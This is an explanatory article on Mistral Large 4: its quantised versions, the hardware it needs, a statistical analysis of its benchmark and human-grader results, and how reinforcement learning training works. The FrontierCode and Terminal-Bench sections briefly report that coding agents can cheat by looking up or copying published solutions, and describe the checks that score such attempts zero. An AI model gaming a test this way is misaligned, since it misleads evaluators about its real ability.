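Unsloth and the group behind llama.cpp have published versions that use well under four bits per parameter. Unsloth's are "dynamic", meaning that the more sensitive parts of the network get more bits than the rest, so the bit counts in their names are only approximate. The smallest "1-bit" file averages about 1.8 bits per parameter.

Unsloth compared most of its versions with the full model on seven kinds of text, including code and long agent sessions. At each position, it checked whether both models ranked the same next token as most likely.

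| Unsloth version | File size | Same top token as the full model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest 1-bit | 233 GB | 90.6% |
| Smallest 2-bit | 302 GB | 93.9% |
| Larger 2-bit | 378 GB | 95.6% |
| Larger 3-bit | 493 GB | 96.6% |
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 97.8% |
| 6-bit | 890 GB | 98.6% |

The first result, which Unsloth describes as retaining 91% of "top-1 accuracy", measures agreement with the full model, and a different token isn't necessarily wrong. Under Mistral's recommended settings, even the full model chooses at random among likely tokens, so it often doesn't use its first choice. Still, in a program of 200 tokens, the smallest version's first choice would differ from the full model's about 19 times, and the 4-bit version's about four times. Some of those differences would be harmless, such as another name for a variable, but one wrong operator can break the program. Only a test on complete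 coding tasks would show how much ability the small versions lose.

Most of the loss in agreement occurs below three bits. Going from six bits to four saves 285 gigabytes and lowers agreement by less than one percentage point. Going from the larger 2-bit version to the smallest 1-bit one saves 145 gigabytes and lowers agreement by five points.

### Who can run it

Companies and public bodies with their own data centres can run Large 4, and so can anyone who rents a suitable server from a cloud provider. An office could not simply plug such a server into an ordinary socket. Vultr lists a power draw of 1,000 watts per B200, so four of them alone use more than a standard European wall socket can safely supply, and the rest of the server and its cooling need additional power.

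Enthusiasts with high-memory computers can run the compressed versions. Unsloth says the smallest should fit in 256 gigabytes of memory, such as a 256-gigabyte Mac Studio or two of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers. The larger 2-bit version needs up to 390 gigabytes, which in practice means a Mac with 512 gigabytes.

A Mac Studio with Apple's M3 Ultra chip is usable for chat but slow for programming. It reads about 819 gigabytes from memory per second, which limits the larger 2-bit version to 44 tokens per second. It also has to process the prompt before it can answer. If a coding agent submits 100,000 tokens of source code, this takes about 10¹⁶ operations. At roughly 30 trillion operations per second, the user waits almost six minutes for the first word.

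An ordinary desktop computer has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. In principle, llama.cpp can leave most of the file on the disk and read each expert when the router selects it. Even with the smallest version, the computer would have to read about seven gigabytes per token, which takes one second on a fast drive. An answer of 5,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, would therefore take nearly an hour and a half. People with one small machine are better off with a smaller model. *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, explains how to run Mistral Small 4 on a single computer with 128 gigabytes of memory.

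### What fine-tuning needs

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on one's own data, takes far more memory if it changes every parameter. The common method stores 16 bytes for each parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for the direction in which to change it, four for a more precise copy and eight for running averages that steady the training. For Large 4 this comes to 16.8 terabytes. Eight servers with eight B300s each have exactly that much memory, but a real project would need more because it must also store the intermediate results of the calculation.

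Most organisations would use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to some of the tables. For a table of 7,168 by 4,096 numbers, the addition can be two narrow tables, 7,168 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they have about 180,000 parameters instead of 29 million, and only these need the 16 bytes each. The machine still has to hold the whole model and the intermediate results for every training example. Mistral recommended the FP8 weights for fine-tuning Large 3. FP8 weights for Large 4 would leave about a terabyte free on a server with eight B300s, which is probably enough for this kind of training if the examples are not too long.

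## How good is it at coding?

Around the time of its release, Mistral Large 4 was one of the three strongest open-weight models in coding tests, together with GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It came first of the three on some automated tests, but only by a point or less, which can easily be luck, so the scores don't show that it was the best of them. The best closed models were far ahead.

Mistral published these results for two of the tests together with the weights:

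| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.8% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.3% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14.2% | not in the chart |
| Muse Spark Open | not in the chart | 6% |
| Beam 1.0 | 2.9% | 3% |

Mistral compares Mistral Large 4 with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro in its cybersecurity chart but not in any of its coding charts, so these results don't show which model is better at coding.

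### What a coding agent's score measures

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, software that connects it to a computer, to open files or run programs. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model writes the next one. The harness also supplies the starting instructions, limits the number of steps and may shorten the conversation when it gets too long.

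A coding score therefore measures a model and its harness together. Artificial Analysis calls each row of its ranking an "agent variant" in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* and lists different reasoning settings separately. It does not name the harness it used for Large 4.

The Coding Agent Index is the plain average of scores on three tests. Version 2.0, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October, used FrontierCode v1.1 (100 tasks), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66) and SWE-Atlas-QnA (124). An agent tries every task three times. An attempt scores zero if it crashes, times out or ends because the model refuses to continue.

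FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench mostly test whether an agent can change a project's code or complete a job in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. SWE-Atlas-QnA, from the data company Scale AI, tests whether the agent understands code. The agent answers questions about how a large codebase behaves, which require tracing the code from file to file, and it must not change the project's own files.

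Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to grade answers in its adapted version of SWE-Atlas-QnA, comparing each answer with a list of criteria and taking five votes on each criterion. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. The 124 questions have 1,306 criteria in total, or about 10.5 per question. An agent that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 58% of the questions.

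### Three accounts of one index score

Artificial Analysis placed Large 4 second among open-weight models on the Coding Agent Index, with 48%, behind GLM-5.3 at 49% and ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 46%. Mistral describes this result as "effectively tied", and its release post calls GLM-5.3 "the leading open-weight model" on the index.

Nolan reported in *Fortune* that Mistral claimed a narrow lead on the index and a tie with GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In its own post, Mistral claimed the narrow lead on Terminal-Bench and the tie on the index. The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped the two results. Nolan attributed the figures to Mistral, so the article isn't separate evidence that Large 4 came first.

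The index score can also mislead when compared with the preview's, because FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software engineering tasks, in the index in October. According to Mistral, the preview scored 61.7% on DeepSWE, 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an average of 49.8%. The released model's 48% on the new index doesn't necessarily mean it is worse than the preview.

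The tests appear to have changed. An average of 48% over three tests is a total of 144 points. If the model scored 41 on Terminal-Bench, it scored 103 on the other two combined, compared with 121 for the preview. Three more weeks of training are unlikely to have made the model that much worse, so the 48% almost certainly comes from the version with FrontierCode.

The same subtraction gives GLM-5.3 a combined 107 points on the other two tests, FrontierCode v1.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA (3 × 49 − 40), and gives DeepSeek the same total (3 × 46 − 31). Both therefore did better than Large 4 on those two tests combined, by an average of about two points per test. Because the published scores are rounded, the true gap could be almost nothing or nearly twice as large. Large 4 ranks above DeepSeek because it did much better on the terminal test.

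Artificial Analysis changed the index again in November, replacing FrontierCode v1.1 with version 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 4.1. The company explains in *Coding Agent Benchmarks* that scores are best compared within one set of tests, so the 48% should not be compared with a newer model's score on the November version.

### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode with maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. The agent being tested receives a real project and a change to make, and the score depends on whether a maintainer would accept the result. Working code can still fail if it is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions.

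Version 2.0 has 132 tasks, which Cognition keeps private so that developers can't train their models on them. Mistral labels its chart with Cognition's name, so Cognition presumably ran the test. Mistral's post doesn't give the number of attempts per task. Artificial Analysis uses three in its own version of the test.

Each task has blocking checks and less serious, non-blocking ones. A blocking check might catch a change that breaks an existing feature, while a non-blocking one might cover a confusing name. A change that fails any blocking check scores zero. One that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%, depending on how many non-blocking checks it also passes.

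Because an acceptable change earns between 70% and full marks, a score of 19.7% means that between 19.7% and 28.1% of Large 4's attempts were acceptable. The share would be 19.7% if every acceptable change earned full marks, and 28.1% if each earned only 70% (0.281 × 0.70 = 0.197). A maintainer would therefore have turned down at least seven out of ten changes from Large 4, the highest-scoring open-weight model in Mistral's chart.

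DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3%, and the same calculation gives it a range of 19.3% to 27.6%, which overlaps almost completely with Large 4's. DeepSeek may have produced a larger number of acceptable changes than Large 4 but received slightly lower marks for each. The difference of 0.4 percentage points between the two scores equals about half of one task.

Cheating is a particular risk here because the agents have internet access and the projects are real, so the maintainers' solutions are often online. According to Artificial Analysis, Cognition's software scans the record of each attempt, and an attempt scores zero if the agent looked up the original solution. An AI judge reviews the evidence in less obvious cases, such as when an agent downloaded a copy of the project from another site.

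### Is a one-point lead real?

Researchers at Stanford University developed Terminal-Bench with the Laude Institute and volunteers from the open-source community. The 66 tasks in version 4.0 go well beyond ordinary programming and include "live-database-cutover", "nextjs-performance", "medical-claims-processing" and "uefi-bootkit". Each task has its own set of automatic tests, and the agent gets credit only if it passes all of them.

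The scores in Mistral's chart come from Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, as Stanciuc also notes. Each model attempted 66 tasks three times, for a total of 198 attempts. Large 4 scored 41%, which is 81 or 82 successes, and GLM-5.3 scored 40%, which is 79 or 80. Large 4 therefore led the open-weight models by one to three successes.

The standard error indicates how much such scores vary by chance. It is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get with an unlimited number of similar tasks. If p is the success rate and n the number of attempts, the usual formula is:

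standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For Large 4, this is √(0.41 × 0.59 / 198) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. GLM-5.3's standard error is practically the same. The error of the difference between them combines the two:

√(0.035² + 0.035²) ≈ 0.049

The lead is therefore one point, with a standard error of about five. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors in each direction, runs from a nine-point lead for GLM-5.3 to an eleven-point lead for Large 4. If the two models were exactly equal, a gap of at least one point would still appear in about 84% of such comparisons. To establish a real one-point lead, Artificial Analysis would need about 18,500 attempts per model, more than 90 times as many as it made.

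This calculation is simplified in two ways. It treats all 198 attempts as independent, although a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. If the three attempts at each task always had the same result, there would in effect be only 66 attempts, and the standard error of the difference would rise to 8.5 points. The calculation also ignores that both models worked on the same tasks. A hard task lowers both scores, so the difference between them is more reliable than it would be if each model had worked on separate tasks. Even if this reduced the standard error to two points, it would still be twice the lead.

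Larger gaps are stronger evidence of a real difference. Mistral Large 4's ten-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is about twice the simple standard error, so the difference is probably real, though not certain. Kimi K3, 20 points behind, is clearly weaker on these tasks, as are Muse Spark Open and Beam 1.0.

On FrontierCode 2.0, the difference between two scores near 20% has a standard error of two to three points if each model made three attempts per task. That is more than Large 4's lead over DeepSeek or GLM-5.3, and roughly equal to its lead over Kimi K3. The Coding Agent Index averages three tests, which lowers the error somewhat, to about two and a half points. Mistral is right to call Large 4's one-point deficit on the index a tie. By the same standard, Large 4 is also tied with DeepSeek on the index, and its first places on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench are ties.

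More attempts would not remove mistakes in the benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.1 kept all 66 tasks but corrected some automatic tests that had rejected valid solutions. Artificial Analysis then rescored the saved attempts with the corrected tests. One wrongly graded task can change a model's score by up to 1.5 points, enough to reverse the order of Large 4 and GLM-5.3.

Terminal-Bench's tasks and solutions are also public. Artificial Analysis has an AI agent read the record of every successful attempt and gives a zero to any that copied the answer from the internet. This check can't detect answers that Large 4 or its rivals may have memorised during training.

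### Why the same test also gives 25%

Artificial Analysis reports a second, much lower score for Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The score used in its general ranking, the Intelligence Index, is 25%, or about 16 of the 66 tasks instead of 27.

Task selection and scoring don't explain the difference. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the Intelligence Index also uses all 66 tasks with three attempts at each, and an attempt must pass every test. Chance is also a poor explanation, because the 16-point gap is more than three times its simple standard error.

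The most likely cause is the harness. For the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis runs every model in mini-swe-agent, which lets the model do little besides run shell commands. It stops the agent after 500 steps and never shortens or summarises the conversation, so the model has to reread all its earlier work, including long error messages and abandoned approaches. In a long attempt, the model may miss the important line among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

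A fuller harness might summarise old steps, keep a list of remaining tasks or offer better tools for editing files. Artificial Analysis does not say which of these features Large 4 had in the Coding Agent Index, or whether the reasoning settings were the same, so this explanation is an inference.

A common harness shows how models compare when they all have the same simple tools, while a harness that suits the model shows what a customer might get from a good coding product. Comparing Large 4's 25% with GLM-5.3's 40% would be unfair to Large 4, since the 40% comes from the Coding Agent Index, and comparing Large 4's 41% with a rival's mini-swe-agent score would be unfair to the rival.

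For someone choosing a model, the 16-point difference matters more than the one-point lead because it is larger than Large 4's advantage over DeepSeek on the same tasks. If the harness caused the difference, a team could lose more by using the wrong harness than it gained by picking the right model.

### What human graders preferred

Mistral's widest margins over open-weight rivals come from people who compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Surge AI, a company that employs professional annotators, showed its graders answers to programming prompts from Large 4 and one other model at a time. According to Mistral, they preferred Large 4 to each open-weight rival it faced:

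| Opponent | Prompts on which graders preferred Large 4 |
| --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% |

Mistral does not give the number of prompts with these results. If graders had no real preference, the share would fall near 50%, with a standard error of 50/√n percentage points for n prompts. The 14-point margin over GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would be unlikely to arise by chance with about 50 prompts or more, while the six-point margin over DeepSeek would need about 270. The first two results are therefore probably real, but the third could be due to chance if Mistral used fewer prompts than that.

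Mistral doesn't say in the release post who paid for Surge's evaluation, but it probably paid for both this one and the earlier one Surge did for the preview. Mistral wrote at the time of the preview that "we also ran" the evaluation with Surge, and Maier discusses that comparison among results that Mistral produced itself or commissioned.

In the earlier comparison, annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. The preview averaged 3.74, ahead of GLM-5.3 (3.60), Kimi K3 (3.59) and the older GLM-5.2 (3.40), but well behind Claude Opus 5 (4.22). These ratings can't be converted into the percentages for the released model, because the method and some of the opponents changed.

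A paying client can't influence a blind grader's vote, but it may have a say in the prompts and opponents, and it can decide whether to publish the results. Mistral doesn't do especially well on Surge's own benchmarks. On *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's test of AI agents on tax work, Large 4 and Kimi K3 both scored 0%, GLM-5.3 scored 0.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 9.2%. The test has little to do with programming, but its results don't suggest that Surge favours its client.

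Human graders may also prefer clear, well-explained code without noticing a rare bug in it, whereas automatic tests detect only the bugs they were written to find, regardless of how the code reads. This may be why Large 4 beat GLM-5.3 comfortably with Surge's graders but only drew level with it on the Coding Agent Index.

Large 4's consistency across the tests is stronger evidence of its coding ability than any of its narrow leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came closest to it on FrontierCode 2.0 and with human graders, but fell well behind on terminal tasks. GLM-5.3 matched it on terminal tasks but did less well with graders. Of the three, only Large 4 finished first, or within a point of first, among the open-weight models in all these comparisons. That supports calling it the best all-rounder, although Mistral selected most of the comparisons itself.

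### How far ahead are the closed models?

Mistral is right to limit its claim to open-weight models. Nolan reports a score of 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. That is about 40 of the 66 tasks, compared with 27 for Large 4. Nolan doesn't name the harness used, and a different harness could account for part of the gap. Still, the 20-point gap is about four times the simple standard error, so luck isn't a reasonable explanation.

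Surge had graders compare answers from Large 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 side by side, which avoids the problem with the harness scores. The graders preferred Opus on 78% of the prompts.

Safety rules complicate comparisons with closed models on the Coding Agent Index. Some tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws, and the developers of closed models often block such work. If the provider blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis repeats it up to ten times and gives it a zero if every repeat fails. Some agents instead switch to another, often weaker, model, and the attempt then counts as usual. A closed model can therefore lose points on tasks it could solve. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of blocked attempts. If 2% were blocked, the index score would be at most two points higher without the blocks.

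### Testing the model on one's own code

Outside evidence on the released model's coding is still mostly benchmark scores, not developers' reports from their own projects. Maier's assessment from 9 November, for example, is based on the published figures and includes no new trials. Benchmarks can't fully replace such trials, because a company may use an unusual programming language or need an agent that works for hours without supervision. Artificial Analysis itself warns that a higher index score does not make an agent the best for every kind of work.

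A team can compare two models itself by giving both the same problems from its own projects, in the harness it intends to use. It should choose problems its programmers have already solved, so they know what a good answer looks like. It should also hide the models' names from the people who judge the results.

Small trials need as much caution as public rankings. Suppose a team tests both models on 50 problems. Both solve 15 and both fail on 23. Large 4 alone solves eight, and GLM-5.3 alone solves four. In total, Large 4 solves 23 problems and GLM-5.3 solves 19, a lead of eight percentage points for Large 4.

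Only the 12 problems on which the models differed help show which is better. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any of those 12, and a split of eight to four or wider would happen about 39% of the time. A split of ten to two or wider would happen about 4% of the time, so that result would give the team good reason to prefer the winner for that kind of work.

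## How does it rank against open and closed models overall?

Large 4 ranks lower on general ability than on coding. At release it scored 26 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, six points behind the best Chinese open-weight models and one point ahead of its closest American rival, Meta's Muse Spark Open. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. In December, Amazon released a model that has probably replaced Large 4 as the leading open-weight model from outside China.

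### What the Intelligence Index contains

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October, two days before Mistral announced the weights. The index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Tasks | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | works on business projects that last several weeks | 91 | 15% |
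| | AutomationBench-AA | carries out office workflows across several apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | answers questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes the code of open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | completes jobs in a terminal | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | carries out research work in a terminal | 70 | 15% |
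| | CritPt v2, hard subset | solves physics research problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | answers factual questions without tools | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | answers difficult expert questions | 1,000 | 10% |

Most of the scores are percentages of tasks solved, but AA-Briefcase works differently. The agent gets up to 500 steps per task and no internet access, and has to find what it needs in a large collection of spreadsheets, emails, interview transcripts and other files. AI judges check its work against a list of criteria. They also compare pairs of submissions for depth of analysis and for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo rating, the system chess players use, and converts it to a score:

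score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

The scale gives GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, a rating of 1,000 at its medium reasoning setting. A model that matches that rating scores 25%, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that the model completed a quarter of the work.

AA-Omniscience measures how much a model knows and how often it makes up answers. Accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, counts for 10% of the index. The other 5% depends on the hallucination rate, which is how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 1,000 of the 3,000 questions correctly, gets 1,500 wrong and declines 500, its accuracy is 33% and its hallucination rate is 1,500 / 2,000 = 75%, so it earns 25% of the marks for avoiding made-up answers.

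### The scores at release

*Mistral*, Artificial Analysis' overview of Mistral's models, lists the released model at two reasoning settings. The table also includes the model's main rivals, scored on the same version of the index.

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4, high reasoning | 26 |
| Muse Spark Open | 25 |
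| Mistral Large 4, preview | 25 |
| Mistral Large 4, medium reasoning | 23 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 5 |

Large 4 is a big advance over Mistral's earlier models. Medium 3.5 scored 5, and Large 4 scored more than four times that even at its medium setting. The medium setting costs about a third less per task than the high one.

The one-point lead over Muse Spark Open is too small to mean much. The standard error of the index follows from the errors of the separate tests. If w is a test's weight and e its standard error, then:

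standard error of the index = √[(w₁ × e₁)² + (w₂ × e₂)² + … ]

Terminal-Bench, for example, has an error of about 3.1 percentage points at Large 4's score of 25%, so it contributes 0.10 × 3.1 = 0.31 points to the overall error. Adding similar estimates for the other tests, including a guess of 40 Elo points for AA-Briefcase, gives a total of 0.7 to 1.2 points. The higher figure applies if repeated attempts at the same task nearly always have the same result. The difference between two models has an error of 1.0 to 1.6 points. Large 4 and Muse Spark Open are therefore tied, but luck is very unlikely to explain the six-point gap to DeepSeek and GLM-5.3.

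Rankings by position are harder to interpret, because they depend on which models are in the list. Maier reports that the released model ranked tenth of 23 in Artificial Analysis' comparison. *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the preview ranked 64th of 225 on the previous version of the index. These ranks, a month apart, are not directly comparable, because the longer list includes many more models and probably counts some of them several times at different reasoning settings.

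### Why the preview fell from 38 to 25

Articles from before 27 October give the preview a score of 38. It fell to 25 only because the index moved to a new version. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The gap between the best closed model and the best published weights grew from 12 points to 26. Le Fil IA's articles are AI-written summaries, and this one is based on a report by the French site ActuIA, so its details deserve some caution.

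About 60% of the tests in version 5 are private or have secret answers, so the fall may mean that the open-weight models had benefited from practice on public tests. The totals also fit another explanation, that the new tests reward abilities Claude Opus 5.5 has and the open-weight models lack, such as working on one project for hundreds of steps.

Version 5 also changed the order among open-weight models. In early October the preview was one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 39. On version 5 the preview was seven points behind.

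### Where the model is strong and weak

In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka, a researcher who writes about how language models are built, breaks Large 4's score down by category, using figures from 2 November:

| Category | Large 4's score |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | 40.6 |
| General | 31.7 |
| Coding | 18.9 |
| Science | 13.0 |

A model's strengths show in how its score in each category compares with its rivals' scores. Scores in different categories can't be compared directly, because the coding tests are extremely hard for every model and more than half of the knowledge work score comes from the converted Elo rating. Large 4's scores therefore don't show that it is twice as good at office work as at programming.

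Large 4 and GLM-5.3 were practically level on coding tests, but GLM-5.3 is six points ahead on the whole index. If their scores are also equal in the index's coding category, GLM-5.3 must lead by an average of eight points in the other three categories (6 × 4 / 3). Large 4's weakness compared with the best Chinese models is therefore probably outside coding, in some mixture of science, office work and general knowledge.

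Large 4's 25% on Terminal-Bench accounts for 10 of the 18.9 points in its coding score. The remaining 8.9 points imply a FrontierCode score of about 15%, compared with 19.7% in Mistral's chart. A different harness may explain the difference.

In science, Large 4 could have solved at most 22% of the terminal tasks, and that assumes it solved none of the physics problems. A laboratory that wants an agent to do research on its own can expect Large 4 to fail most tasks of this difficulty.

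The general score doesn't show how often Large 4 makes things up, because it also includes accuracy and HLE-Diamond. For example, two models that each score 30% on HLE-Diamond would both get a general score of 31.7 if one had 30% accuracy and a 61.5% hallucination rate and the other had 40% accuracy and an 81.5% hallucination rate. The second model knows more, but is much more likely to invent an answer when it doesn't know. The first may be the better choice for a user who can't check the answers.

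### Business workflows

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. Artificial Analysis runs 657 private tasks from finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and customer support. The agent works in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and has up to 50 turns to find and use the right functions.

Each task has objectives the agent must achieve and guardrails it must not violate. An agent that achieves four of five objectives scores 80%, but it scores zero if it also breaks a guardrail, for instance by changing a record it should have left alone. A program checks the final state of the simulated apps, so the result doesn't depend on an AI judge.

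Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 devancé d'un point par Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that the preview scored 60% and Muse Spark Open 50%. With 657 tasks, the standard error of the difference is less than three points, so the ten-point lead is almost certainly real. The scoring gives partial credit, so 60% doesn't mean the preview finished 60% of the workflows. A company would still need someone to check for missing steps.

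### Finance and law

In its October announcement, Mistral called the model state-of-the-art among open models in finance and law. These claims rest on Mistral's own presentation of results for the preview, which included charts for tests named "Finance Agent" and "Harvey's Legal Agent".

The finance test is probably the benchmark of that name from the testing company Vals AI, in which an agent searches company filings to answer questions a financial analyst would ask. The legal test comes from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Artificial Analysis runs its own version with 120 tasks, in which an agent has to produce finished legal documents. Three AI judges check each document against a list of criteria, and a judge's vote counts only if the document meets all of them. A single serious fabrication, such as a court case that doesn't exist, reduces the task's score to zero.

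A model can rank first among open-weight models under rules this strict and still fail most of the tasks, so a law firm should check the score before relying on a claim of first place.

### Locating objects in images

Mistral also says that Large 4 beats leading closed models at visual grounding, or finding the place in an image that matches a description. According to Maier, Mistral measured Large 4 at 42% on a test called Dense 200, against 41% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

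In tests of this kind, the model usually gives the coordinates of a box around each object, and a program compares it with a box a person drew. The program divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the score is 0.67. Many tests accept a box that scores above 0.5.

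Maier writes that a one-point margin "says little either way". If the test has 200 images, as its name suggests, and each is scored as right or wrong, the difference would have a standard error of about five points. The result is good evidence that Large 4 can compete with a much stronger general model on this one skill, but it doesn't establish that Large 4 is better.

### European languages

There is little independent evidence of how well the model performs in European languages. The Intelligence Index is mainly in English, so the scores above don't show how well it performs in the European Union's other official languages.

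Artificial Analysis has a Multilingual Index, based on about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages. It covers only six of the European Union's 24 official languages: English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Polish, Dutch and Greek are among those left out. The questions test whether a model understands a language and knows the answer, but not how well it writes, so a public authority that wants letters in correct Finnish would have to ask Finnish speakers to judge some.

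### "Any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe"

Mistral's claim that the preview far outperformed its American and European rivals does not cover Chinese models. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) lists Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek as developers with open models ahead of the preview. Chinese models already led in April, when the three best open-weight models were Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

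Even with Chinese models excluded, the claim doesn't hold for general ability. On 19 October, Muse Spark Open led the preview by 39 points to 38 on the old index. The two were level at 25 on the new index, and the released model's lead is within the margin of error. Mistral may not have had Muse Spark Open's score when it wrote the announcement, since Downing's list from 9 October doesn't include Meta.

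The claim is much stronger for agents. The preview scored 27% on Terminal-Bench in the old index, against 8% for Muse Spark Open. It also won clearly on AutomationBench, and won five of the ten tests overall. Muse Spark Open must have made up the difference on the others, so a company that mainly wants answers to questions may find Meta's model just as good.

### The ranking in December 2026

Two important open-weight releases followed Large 4. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Ergo is almost the same size as Large 4, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active.

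*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the leading models on 3 December using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. That index is a separate scale for comparing models over longer periods, so its scores can't be compared with Large 4's score of 26.

| Model | Progress Index | Time since a closed model first reached that score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | leads the index |
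| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 177 days |

The last column shows how far each open-weight model was behind the closed ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier, in early September. By this measure, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. The closed developers' true lead may be larger, because they may have had equally good models before releasing them.

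Ergo is probably ahead of Large 4, though Raschka gives no score for Large 4. Artificial Analysis compared open and closed models on version 5 of its index, and included Kimi K3.1 Pro before its weights were public. Le Fil IA's account of that comparison implies a 12-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, which would put Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 46, or 20 points above Large 4. On the Progress Index, Ergo is only 14 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, less than half of Kimi's distance from Claude Fable 5.2. Unless the two indexes rank models very differently, Ergo is much closer to Kimi K3.1 Pro than Large 4 is.

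Large 4 had therefore probably lost its general lead outside China by 1 December, about a month after the weights came out. That lead was never more than a point over Muse Spark Open. Ergo doesn't affect the narrower claim in Downing's headline that the preview was the best model from outside both the United States and China.

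## What did three more weeks of training change?

The biggest measured change is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models complete tasks in a terminal. The preview scored 28%, and the released model scored 41% with 30% fewer output tokens. Large 4's score for general ability hardly changed. Pierre Stock of Mistral told Nolan that the gains came from three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

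### How a coding agent learns from scored attempts

In its main training run, a model learns to predict text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own text and learns from how well that text worked. Each practice task needs instructions, an isolated computer and an automatic check, which developers together call an environment. For example, the task might be to repair a function that gives wrong dates in leap years, and the check might be a set of tests that the model can't see.

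The model tries the same task several times. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, then compares each attempt with the others:

relative score = score of the attempt − average score of the group

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the leap-year task:

| Attempt | What the model did | Tokens | Tests | Score | Relative score |
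| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | corrected the faulty line | 20,000 | passed | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | rewrote the whole function | 60,000 | passed | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | changed the wrong line | 40,000 | failed | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | stopped before finding the fault | 30,000 | failed | 0 | −0.5 |

For each attempt, the training algorithm calculates which way to shift every parameter to make that attempt more likely. If d₁ to d₄ are these directions, the update is:

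parameter change = step size × (0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ − 0.5d₃ − 0.5d₄)

The model becomes slightly more likely to work as it did in the two successful attempts, and slightly less likely to repeat the failures. The change is small because four attempts are weak evidence. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so a pointless command in attempt 1 also becomes more likely. Over thousands of tasks this effect mostly cancels out, since pointless commands occur in failed attempts too.

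The developer can also favour short solutions by, for example, deducting 0.1 from a successful attempt's score for every 20,000 tokens. Attempts 1 and 2 then score 0.9 and 0.7, and the group's average falls to 0.4. The relative scores become +0.5, +0.3, −0.4 and −0.4, so the update favours the shorter of the two solutions. A deduction like this could explain why Large 4 came to use fewer tokens, but Mistral has not confirmed that it used one.

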